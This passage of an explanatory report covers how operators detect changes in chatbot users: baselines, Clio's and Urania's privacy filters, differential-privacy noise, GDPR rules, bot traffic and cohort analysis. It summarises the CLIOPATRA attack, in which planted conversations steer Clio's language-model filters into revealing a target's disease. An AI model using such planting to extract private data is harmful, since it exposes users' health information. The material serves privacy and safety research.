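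Both versions work here because they compare each conversation with the original rate of 0.2%. Operators have good reason to update the baseline, because an old one will eventually trigger alarms about harmless changes. Leong recommends a rolling baseline for long-term monitoring, but reports no test of how well it handles gradual change. Even with quarterly updates, at-risk conversations would grow by only about 50% between updates, and after four updates the baseline would include the entire fivefold rise.

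Statistical methods can limit false alarms across updates, but they don't prevent a slow rise from becoming part of each new baseline. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors errors in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Across 100 updates, one version kept the chance of a false alarm at 4.9%, within a limit of 10%. A monitor could stay within such a limit and still never report a rise absorbed in this way.

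Monitors that adjust automatically to harmless changes carry a similar risk. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) present a monitor that adapts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises an alarm about changes it can't adapt to. Their example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They treat a mild shift towards young adults as benign, because the training data include many young people and their risk is lower and easier to predict. On a chatbot, a safety team may need to know about a shift towards younger users even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

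An operator can avoid missing a slow rise by keeping two baselines. A rolling baseline detects sudden changes, and a fixed one, which only a person can replace, shows how far traffic has moved since it was set. The fixed baseline requires stored counts for important labels such as "at risk", and a sample of old conversations to relabel when the classifier changes. It also takes more staff time, because every lasting change, even a harmless one, eventually triggers an alarm, and someone has to investigate it and decide whether to accept the new level as normal.

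## What privacy protection and missing data hide

A fixed baseline requires old counts and conversations, but an operator often has good reason not to keep them, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. The usual ways of protecting users' privacy, such as deleting conversations, removing personal details and hiding small groups, also remove much of the evidence that a new group has arrived.

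### Short retention

Suppose an operator deletes every conversation after 30 days. Over a year, at-risk conversations grow at a constant percentage rate from 200 to 1,000 in every 100,000, and the operator only starts labeling them at the end of the year. The oldest conversations it still holds are from when the figure was already about 876. It would find a rise of 14% and could easily dismiss it.

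Stored weekly counts avoid this problem only for labels that already existed, and only while the classifier stays the same.

The operator could keep a small sample of conversations for longer, favouring those with high risk scores so that the sample includes enough at-risk ones. But the operator would then be storing its users' most sensitive conversations the longest.

Storing embeddings instead of text may not protect people much better. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warns in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* that re-identification is more likely to succeed when data contain individual records with many dimensions and fine detail (EDPB, 2026). Embeddings that store 768 numbers for each conversation fit that description.

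### How Clio's filters hide small groups

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic, has four privacy filters:

1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private details.
2. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster leaves out private details again.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

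Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect of privacy protection on 5,000 conversations, using an automated auditor that scores text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which Anthropic considers unacceptable. After the first filter, the figure fell to about 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4.

Removing personal details can remove the user's age. *CLIOPATRA* had several models summarise 100 synthetic medical conversations that included an age, following Clio's instruction to omit personal information. Claude Haiku 3 kept the age in 22% of its summaries, a Qwen model in 44% and a Gemma model in 2%. Each retained age is a privacy failure, but a count of teenagers based on such summaries would still miss most of them and would change with the model. A separate question about the user's age band would work better.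 Clio also did not support analysis by geography when Tamkin and colleagues described it in 2024, so it could not have shown growth in use in one country.

Minimum sizes delay the discovery of small groups. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the minimum number of users also applies to overlaps between clusters. Suppose the minimum is 50, and a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 200 at-risk conversations, each from a different person, of which 30 are in Spanish. Analysts would see no figure for the Spanish group until it had grown by two-thirds, and they would then be unable to tell whether it had grown from 30 or from 0.

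The minimum number of accounts can also hide heavy use by a few people. For example, the results would omit 12 accounts that send 5,000 scam requests a week but include 60 people who each ask for a pancake recipe.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a minimum cluster size on 3,000 synthetic conversations, many of which contained planted email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings. When the cluster summaries quoted conversations, they leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. A minimum of 25 conversations per cluster, combined with automatic redaction, stopped every measured leak but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, and so probably a similar share of the conversations. However, a new group of users would probably first appear in a small cluster, which the minimum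 would hide.

Clio's last filter can hide a local emergency. If many pupils at one school asked for help after a classmate's suicide and the cluster's description named the school, Clio would remove the cluster because it identified a specific institution. A safety team would urgently want to see that cluster.

### What outside researchers receive

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users using Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received aggregated results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves.

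This arrangement also hid mistakes. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to check. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public, but some questions that worked well there still gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. In its guidance to the researchers, Anthropic warns that asking "what went wrong in this conversation?" will produce a problem for every conversation unless the model is allowed to answer "nothing". A safety team could mistake those results for a surge in harm.

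Anthropic also withheld or edited descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, though it generally shared what they had attempted. The affected clusters covered about 3 to 4% of conversations in each study. Anthropic told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why, but an outsider could not use the results to track the spread of a new jailbreak.

Each study used a separate random sample, so outsiders could not follow users over time to tell whether the mix of users had changed or the same users were behaving differently. Anthropic says it would reconsider the privacy risks if it ever supported such research.

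### The dispute over informal protection

Clio's filters do not mathematically guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues consider formal guarantees difficult to apply to rich text descriptions, and rely on several imperfect filters so that one can catch what another misses. *CLIOPATRA* tested whether an attacker could defeat all the filters at once. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations designed to be clustered with that person's and to make the published description reveal more about them.

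The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed synthetic medical conversations, one at a time, into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of the targets and was almost always right. When it ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of the targets but was right every time.

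Larger samples gave more protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets whose disease leaked fell from 26% in a sample of 1,000 to 2% in a sample of 100,000. The last filter accepted all 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score.

In Anthropic's outside audit, however, the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London could not identify any users after two weeks of trying. The lab worked from the clusters that Anthropic was about to publish from the three studies, and it did link one of them to a popular open-source software project.

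The audit assumed an outsider who works only from what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic considered it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant conversations, because the attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and the conversations would have to get through random sampling, clustering and review. It separately judged the risk from dishonest researchers to be small, because researchers never see conversations and Anthropic checks their study designs.

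*CLIOPATRA* objects that this adversary is too weak. A researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn about a study in advance and plant conversations. Privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to plant enough of them, potentially millions. The paper cites Anthropic's own misuse report as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate at that scale.

Random sampling protects a particular person better than this reply suggests. In the experiments, the data always included the target's conversation. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, that conversation has a 0.1% chance of being included, however many others the attacker plants. An attacker who would accept any victim from a long list has a better chance that at least one is included. The audit gives little reassurance about that case, because it tested what readers can learn from finished results, not whether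 the filters withstand planted conversations.

In response to the audit, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies to prevent more links like the one to the software project. This will probably make small groups harder to see.

### Differential privacy and weekly counts

Differential privacy replaces judgments about likely attackers with a mathematical limit. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be a program that produces a result with some randomness. For every set of possible results *E*, the program must satisfy

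$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person can affect the result, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including a person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the attacker already knows.

To publish a count within this limit, an operator can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √2/ε. This amount of noise is enough only if one person can change the count by at most 1, so the operator should count people instead of conversations. With ε = 1, the standard deviation is only about 1.4.

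Repeated counts are much noisier because their privacy costs add up. If each user has a total budget of 1 for a year of weekly counts, each count gets 1/52 of it:

$$\text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sqrt2}{1/52}=52\sqrt2\approx74$$

The change in the running example can still be detected despite this noise. Suppose 100,000 people use the service each week, and the number at risk rises from 200 to 1,000. The noise in the difference between two weekly counts has a standard deviation of about 104, and the rise of 800 is almost eight times that.

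A group of 30 at-risk users in one country would not be visible, because the noise would make its published count negative in about 28% of weeks. Even growth from 30 to 150 users would be hard to distinguish from noise, which alone would produce a rise of at least 120 between two given weeks about 11% of the time.

Publishing less often reduces the noise:

| Counts published per year | Standard deviation of the noise in each | Rise from 30 to 150, divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the difference |
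|---|---|---|
| 52 | 74 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 15 |

An operator that publishes quarterly may learn of a change three months late. It could instead average the weekly counts, which uses no extra privacy budget and would show the rise from 30 to 150 clearly after about seven weeks at each level. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, would also help. With δ set at one in 100,000, it would reduce the weekly standard deviation from 74 to about 27, though that is still nearly as large as the group of 30.

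Splitting the count by country uses no additional privacy budget if each user belongs to only one country. But each country's count gets as much noise as a single global count would, even if the country is small. The sum of 50 such counts would have noise with a standard deviation of about 520, enough to obscure even the rise from 200 to 1,000 between two weeks. An operator that wants both global and national figures should therefore reserve part of the budget for a separate global count. Splitting by label uses more of the budget because one user can receive several labels. With ten overlapping labels, the noise in each label's weekly count would have a standard deviation of about 735.

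Only results that leave the protected system need the noise. A safety team with access to the raw counts could run its alarms without it, but outside researchers could not check those alarms from the published figures. A privacy budget of 1 a year adds up to 5 over five years, so an operator with a fixed lifetime limit would eventually have to stop publishing.

### Urania's formal guarantee

*Urania*, from researchers at Google, applies differential privacy to descriptions of conversation clusters. Its clustering program adds noise and releases only the cluster centres. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that appear too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description from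 the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a language model recognising private information.

The researchers tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from a similar system without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's descriptions. Urania covered 91% of the topics without noise, 72% with the weakest protection, and 8% with the strongest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with the weakest protection to 300 with the strongest. If the remaining clusters cover the same conversations, they are about 12 times as large on average, so a small at-risk group would probably be merged into a broader topic.

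Even the strongest privacy setting used a total ε of about 5, five times the yearly budget in the example above. Its guarantee also applied to each conversation rather than each person, so someone with 20 conversations would have much weaker protection.

Between the two weakest privacy settings, Urania's cluster count fell by 11%, but its topic coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the clustering systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, but could not tell which. With a fixed keyword list, descriptions also can't mention a topic such as self-harm if no keyword refers to it. The researchers leave continuous updating with new conversations as an open problem, so Urania is better suited to an occasional public report than to weekly monitoring.

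*CLIOPATRA* also tested its attack on Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, 48% of the attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. With an ε of 50, 65% were correct. These results show that noise can help in practice, but both values of ε are too high to give a strong guarantee, so the results don't show that these settings are safe. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both Urania and the attack.

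### Safety runs without the filters

Anthropic lifts some of Clio's privacy protections when it looks for abuse. In these runs, Clio skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and Anthropic can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and that Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts on the basis of a cluster.

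With the minimum sizes removed, the 12 scam accounts could appear as a cluster, and staff could investigate them. But users' privacy would then depend on Anthropic's access controls, because an employee who misused that access, or an intruder, could identify the accounts from the results. Outsiders know little about how well the controls work, because the Imperial audit covered only data for publication, and the threat model behind it explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of Clio.

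The exemption seems justified when the goal is to detect abuse. A company can't stop a small fraud ring that its own tools hide, and filters designed for publication add little protection against staff who may already read flagged conversations.

The choice is harder when the users are vulnerable. Tamkin and colleagues say the exemption is needed to find and act against accounts that break Anthropic's rules, but a person in crisis has not broken any. Keeping the filters on may hide a growing group of such people, while turning them off could let staff compile a list of accounts whose owners may be suicidal. An operator could instead give its safety team exact counts for a fixed at-risk label, broken down by age band and country but not linked to accounts. Very small counts might still identify someone, so the team would have to keep them internal.

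### What the law lets an operator infer

In the EU, the main legal limit is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and several other traits, unless an exception applies. The list, quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, does not include age. An operator that estimates users' ages still needs an ordinary legal basis, but doesn't have to meet the stricter conditions for health data.

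Article 9 of the GDPR also covers inferred traits. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes a 2022 ruling by the EU's highest court that publishing the name of someone's partner is covered because it can reveal their sexual orientation. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the court included information that can be learned only by deduction or cross-referencing. An "at-risk" label on a user's account is therefore very likely to be health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

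The law is less clear about how accurate the inference must be. Matheson notes that the UK regulator's guidance depends on how certain an inference is. In the running example, only 15% of the classifier's flags are correct at first, so one could argue that a flag reveals little about anyone's health. This argument is weaker in the EU, because the EU court held in a 2023 case involving Meta that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

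One exception to Article 9 is explicit consent. But people in crisis may be less likely than others to agree to such analysis, and a count based on consent would then understate their number. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, so an operator cannot rely only on its own view that monitoring serves the public.

Anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, so an operator may keep them as long as it likes. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data can safely count as anonymous if they pass three tests:

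- **No record isolation:** nobody can pick out one person's record.
- **No linkage:** nobody can connect the data with other information about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific conclusion about an individual.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a count of 1,000 at-risk conversations in a large country would probably qualify as anonymous, while a count of two in a village might not. To produce either count, the operator must first label identifiable users' conversations, and the GDPR applies to that labelling. The guidelines are not final, and their public consultation ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

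The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A table of clusters may be anonymous for the researchers at Oxford even though Anthropic still has the conversations behind it. But if a developer processes requests on behalf of a firm that can identify its customers, the draft guidelines treat the data as personal for the developer too. Even a developer acting for its own purposes would probably be handling personal data when it uses a hashed user identifier, because the identifier lets it distinguish one user from others and treat that user differently.

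Proposed EU reforms may not make at-risk labels easier to use. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal left the definition of sensitive data unchanged (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the proposals included an exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. An operator that deliberately labels people as at-risk would have trouble qualifying for this exception.

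A separate 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act concerns the use of sensitive data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The amendment might help an operator check whether a safeguard works worse for one group, but counting people in crisis is a different purpose from detecting bias.

### Traffic the developer cannot see or attribute

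Some traffic never enters the developer's statistics. Zero-retention agreements prevent the developer from storing some organisations' conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio excludes trusted organisations with such agreements, even from safety runs. Clio's published results also omit business and API traffic, and OpenAI's Signals similarly leaves out enterprise accounts.

If zero-retention customers send enough of the traffic, the entire rise from 200 to 1,000 could occur among them while the developer still measures 0.2%. The same could happen among the minors missing from Signals.

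Customers who switch to zero retention can also create a false signal. If firms that account for 30,000 of every 100,000 conversations switch, and none of their conversations are at-risk, the measured prevalence rises from 0.2% to 0.29% even though the users and their behaviour are the same. An operator can guard against this by recording what share of all requests its counts cover in each period, and by comparing only customers who were visible in both periods.

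A model's developer can see API traffic more easily than it can tell which users sent it. Anthropic runs Clio on part of the traffic to its own API for safety investigations. But a tutoring app with 40,000 pupils may send all its requests through one account. If requests suggesting that a pupil is at risk increase fivefold, the model's developer can't tell whether more pupils are in crisis or a few are writing more often, unless the app attaches user identifiers.

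Developers of open-weight models see even less of their users. They publish the model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without sending the developer any requests. Download figures reveal little about the users, since one download may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

Open-weight models also make a hosted service's figures harder to interpret. If a company bans a fraud ring and abusive requests then fall, the ring may have given up, or it may be running an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer can count its requests.

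## Telling a change of users from other causes

An alarm shows that a rate has changed, but not why. If at-risk conversations have risen from 0.2% to 1% of traffic, the cause may be new users, but it may also be a warmer model, exam season or a labelling model that makes more mistakes. Each possible cause has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Changed labelling | Run the current labelling model on stored baseline conversations |
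| Bots | Look for identical openings, constant activity day and night, and few returning users |
| Model update | Keep some randomly chosen users on the old model and compare |
| New feature | Recount without the conversations that use the feature |
| Price change | Compare with countries or plans where the price stayed the same |
| News event | See whether long-standing users changed on the same day, and whether the change fades |
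| Season | Compare with the same weeks of the previous year |

The labelling check should come first, because most of the other checks rely on the labels.

The clearest way to tell whether an update caused a change is to keep some randomly chosen users on the old model. Both groups then have about the same mix of users and are exposed to the same news. If at-risk conversations increase equally in both, the update is probably not the cause. An operator that has already updated everyone can compare the first messages of conversations with later ones. People write the first message before the model has answered, so a rise that appears only in later messages suggests that the model's answers caused it. This check is less reliable for regular users, whose past conversations may influence how they start the next one.

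Two releases could explain a spike in ChatGPT use in spring 2025. An economist's blog post, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), links it to o3, a new reasoning model. But Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that messages about images and other media spiked that April, after OpenAI released new image-generation tools. Counting the traffic again without those messages would show how much of the spike the image tools explain.

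Any of these events can also change who the users are. A price cut may bring in students, and a voice feature may bring in people who find typing hard. Even after the operator knows what caused the change, it still has to find out whether different people arrived or the same people behaved differently.

### Checking whether the model changed

A developer knows when it updates its model, but a company that builds on the API may not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to find out. Every hour, a program sends the model the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests even when the model has not changed, so the program compares averages over 24 requests with averages over the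 next 24.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints, each an address at which one provider serves one model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected model changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a model change would fall in the week before an alarm by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so a company that finds one there has good reason to suspect it caused the alarm. The rate varied by provider, though, with 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

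Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two others did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from the old one running on new hardware or software.

Finding no change at an endpoint is weaker evidence that the model stayed the same. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. For the live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule to avoid false alarms. They flagged a change only if the difference was far outside its usual range and the log probabilities had moved by more than 1 on average, which means that a typical token's probability had risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. This rule might miss a subtle update that made the model more sympathetic. The method also requires log probabilities,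 and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

Where it works, the check costs very little. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly requests to one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year.

### New users who were largely automated

Automated-looking traffic in WildChat surged after September 2024. The number of unique internet addresses rose along with the number of conversations, while the share of conversations from addresses seen before fell sharply. From these counts alone, the surge could be mistaken for an influx of new users.

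To identify the automated traffic, Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if it was one of at least 100 in the collection that began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which accounted for 39% of the collection. Nine of the ten most common templates appeared mainly in intense bursts after September 2024. Programs were apparently using the free service to translate recipes, check job advertisements and write descriptions of films.

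Removing the templated conversations shrank the spikes by more than half, but the numbers of conversations and addresses remained unusually high. Some of the remaining conversations were probably automated too, since the definition of "templated" does not cover programs that change a name or date in their opening lines. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore left the later months out of their main analysis.

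Automated traffic can hide a real change among people. Suppose bots grow from 0% to 39% of conversations, and none of their conversations are at-risk. If the at-risk share of conversations with people rises from 0.2% to 1%, the operator measures a rise from 0.2% to only 0.61%.

Discarding all templated traffic is also risky for a safety team. The most common template, used in about 200,000 conversations, had the model act as a playful member of a chat group for the game Blockman Go. Real players may have been writing to the model through somebody else's software, and some of them could have been vulnerable.

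### Splitting a change into shares and rates

After ruling out faulty labels and bots, an operator can calculate how much of a change comes from the mix of users. Let *s* be a group's share of conversations and *r* the rate of some topic within the group, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the current period. The overall rate *R* is the sum of share times rate over all groups, and its change splits in the same way as the change in traffic as a whole:

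$$R_1-R_0=\sum_g(s_{1g}-s_{0g})\,r_{0g}+\sum_g s_{1g}\,(r_{1g}-r_{0g})$$

The first sum is the part due to group shares, and the second is the part due to rates within groups.

Suppose new users go from 20% to 50% of traffic. Emotional topics make up 6% of their conversations and 2% of everyone else's, in both periods. The overall rate is then

$$0.2\times6\%+0.8\times2\%=2.8\%\qquad\text{before, and}\qquad0.5\times6\%+0.5\times2\%=4.0\%\qquad\text{after.}$$

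The part due to shares is 0.3 × 6% − 0.3 × 2%, or 1.2 percentage points, which is the entire rise. The part due to rates is zero, because nobody's behaviour changed.

If the rates also rise, to 7% for new users and 2.5% for everyone else, the overall rate reaches 4.75%. With the formula, 1.2 points of the rise come from the change in shares and 0.75 from the change in rates. Using the new rates in the first sum and the old shares in the second gives 1.35 and 0.6 instead. An operator can report both versions, or their average.

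Changes in user groups' shares and rates can also cancel out in an average. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, people spent an average of 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app in November 2025, only about 6% more than in March, although the number of users was growing fast. If half of November's users were newcomers who averaged 12 minutes, the others must have averaged 22, more than a third above the March average.

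The formula also limits how much a change in shares can explain. If each group's rate stays fixed, a change in shares can't move the average by more than the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. In the running example, a change in shares alone could raise the rate of at-risk conversations to 1% only if at least one group already had a rate of 1% or more.

The result can depend on how the operator groups its users. If distressed teenagers start using the model in every country at once, the rate rises within each country. If the operator groups users by country, the formula then attributes the whole increase to behaviour, even though nobody's behaviour changed.

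Grouping people by how recently they joined causes a different problem, because people change groups over time. Suppose the newcomers in the example keep discussing emotional topics in 6% of their conversations, but after six months the operator stops counting them as new. If they account for half of the conversations in the "everyone else" group, that group's rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The operator can avoid this false change in behaviour by using fixed groups, called cohorts, such as everyone who joined in the first quarter of 2026.

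If 20 of 100 equally active users start sending four times as many messages, their share of all messages rises from 20% to 50% even though no new users have arrived. An operator should therefore count users as well as messages before concluding that new users have arrived.

Anthropic has used this kind of split to compare Claude Code, its coding agent, with its chat and office products. People gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, on a scale from 1 to 5. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output, and one-third from differences in what they asked for.

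### Following the same people over time

Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Bing Copilot is the most direct test of whether individuals or the mix of users had changed. To study changes in individuals, they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more, which gave 812,650 conversations. They divided each person's active days into four equal stages and compared the first with the last. To study changes in the population, they divided the six months into quarters and measured the same things in a daily sample of conversations.

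Individual users' sentences, whose length the researchers used to measure complexity, grew by only 6 to 10%, and the share of their tasks that a language model judged complete grew by 0 to 2%. These changes were about a third as large as the changes across the whole population and about a tenth as large as the differences between light and heavy users, which were present from people's earliest conversations.

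On some measures, individuals moved in the opposite direction to the population. The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half in the population but fell among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days. People also settled into routines, and the number of different purposes and subjects in their conversations fell by roughly 10 to 30%.

Hicke and Tomlinson base their conclusion that new users drove the population's changes on a comparison of people who started earlier with people who started later. That comparison covers only people with one to four days of use, while the comparison of stages needs at least four active days, so the two tests describe mostly different people.

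The researchers' data selection may also have exaggerated the changes in the population. They excluded people seen between January and March from the daily sample too, so it doesn't represent the whole service. In early April, almost nobody in it had had time to become a regular. By September, it included regulars who had joined since April, and regulars write more complex messages. Average complexity could therefore have risen even if each month's newcomers were alike. The comparison of light users suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because people with similar levels of use still differed by starting date.

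Averages over individuals can also hide change. If half the users became more talkative about their feelings and half less, the average could stay the same. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this limit. It matters for safety because a small group could get much worse without visibly moving the average.

### Why ChatGPT's users seem to change more

The 50% rise in daily messages that OpenAI found among people six months after they joined ChatGPT need not contradict the Copilot results, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI compared the total number of messages a person sent in the latest 28 days with the total from the first 28. Hicke and Tomlinson compared only what people did on days when they used Copilot. Someone who goes from ten days of use a month to fifteen, and does the same things on each of those days, sends 50% more messages but shows no change in the Copilot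 study.

OpenAI also reported that people doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, while Copilot users narrowed their range. OpenAI's count is cumulative, so it cannot fall. Suppose someone does four kinds of task in the first month and three in each later month, one of them new each time. After four more months, the count has doubled to eight, although the person does fewer kinds of task each month than at the start.

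The samples may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI left out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after joining, and doesn't say how it treated those who stopped later. Suppose ten people each send 100 messages in the first month, then five leave and the other five increase to 150. Use grows by 50% among those who remain, but the whole group sends 25% fewer messages.

The increase may also depend more on the date than on how long people had been using ChatGPT. OpenAI's sample covers accounts created from mid-October 2025, with activity up to the end of May 2026. Only accounts created by the end of November could reach six months in that time, and they all did so in April or May. A better model released that winter could have raised everyone's use. In its summary of the 2025 study, OpenAI attributes its cohorts' growing activity to improved models and newly discovered uses. Comparing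 one-month-old accounts in May with one-month-old accounts in November would help separate the two explanations.

Long-standing users may also stop increasing their use. According to a study summary on the technology site Slashdot, their daily activity had levelled off since June 2025, and almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. However, the study's data ended in July, so they cover at most two months of the plateau, at a time when many students were on holiday.

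Data on what people use ChatGPT for are stronger evidence that the Copilot result doesn't apply everywhere. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total in about a year. According to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not*, later cohorts had a larger non-work share than earlier ones, but the differences were relatively small. A change in the mix of cohorts can't raise the average by more than the gap between them, so most of the rise must have happened within cohorts.

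Part of that rise may still reflect a change of users, because people who used ChatGPT for work may have left their cohorts, for example by moving to an employer's account. Even so, an operator has to follow its own users rather than assume that new arrivals explain most changes in its traffic, as they apparently did on Copilot.

### Comparing new and long-standing users

An operator without long records can take a single week's conversations and compare users who joined at different times. Anthropic did this for a week in February 2026. People who had signed up for Claude a year earlier used it for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. People who had been members for at least six months were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap in success narrowed to about 3 points when Anthropic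 compared people doing the same tasks, and was about 4 points when it also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with experience, but acknowledges that early adopters may always have been more skilled and that people who got poor results may have left. The Copilot study makes these alternatives more plausible, since its heavy users did better from the start and individuals improved very little. But its measure of success partly reflected how concrete a request was, so the study doesn't settle the question. The cause matters to a safety team when a growing group gets worse answers. The problem may fade as people learn if the cause is inexperience, but it will probably persist if these users have different needs.

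Anthropic's figures also show how several causes can combine in one change. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer service. Anthropic mentions an increase in sign-ups that brought more casual users. But even if new accounts (44% personal use) had replaced every year-old account (38%), that would explain only 6 points of the 7-point rise. The real change in the mix of accounts was surely much smaller.

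The school calendar probably contributed as well. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. If those conversations had disappeared and nothing else had changed, personal use would have risen from 35% to 38%. The other 4 points of the increase could have come from casual newcomers, from programmers moving to Claude Code, or from existing users' changing habits. To tell these causes apart, Anthropic would need to follow the same accounts from November to February and compare the changes with those in the same months a year earlier.

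## Noticing new groups of abusers

When new accounts are behind a change in traffic, the operator still has to find out whether they belong to ordinary newcomers or to a group that is abusing the service. A single conversation often can't settle this. A request for search keywords about garden furniture is harmless, but if 3,000 new accounts make the same request in a week, somebody is probably running a spam business. The signs of such a group appear in different places and at different times:

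| Sign | Who can see it | When it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar prompts from many accounts | The developer, or an app company for its own traffic | Once the group is large enough to form a cluster | A school assignment, or a popular prompt |
| Burst of new accounts | Whoever runs the sign-up page | Often before the first abusive request | An advertisement or a product launch |
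| Shared payment or network details | Whoever handles payments and logins | At sign-up or first payment | A university network, or a VPN |
| Sudden growth of one cluster | The developer | After the abuse has begun to spread | A news event or a new feature |
| Talk on outside forums | Anyone who can read the forum | Sometimes before wide use | Curiosity, research or boasting |

### Groups that Clio found

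Tamkin and colleagues report three groups that Anthropic found by clustering conversations from Claude's free and Pro users. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so Anthropic could detect the group only from the number of accounts making the same request.

In another large cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to engage Claude in sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. The third group was several high-traffic accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

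In all three cases, Anthropic's Trust and Safety team reviewed the suspicious cluster and investigated the accounts before removing them. Tamkin and colleagues give no dates or numbers of accounts, so the cases show that clustering can find such groups but not how quickly it finds them.

Several of the groups used formats that simple text matching would have missed. Clio could still group their conversations because it compares the meaning of requests. But it also groups people who aren't working together. If a teacher gives 200 pupils the same assignment, their requests will look coordinated.

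### Account farms

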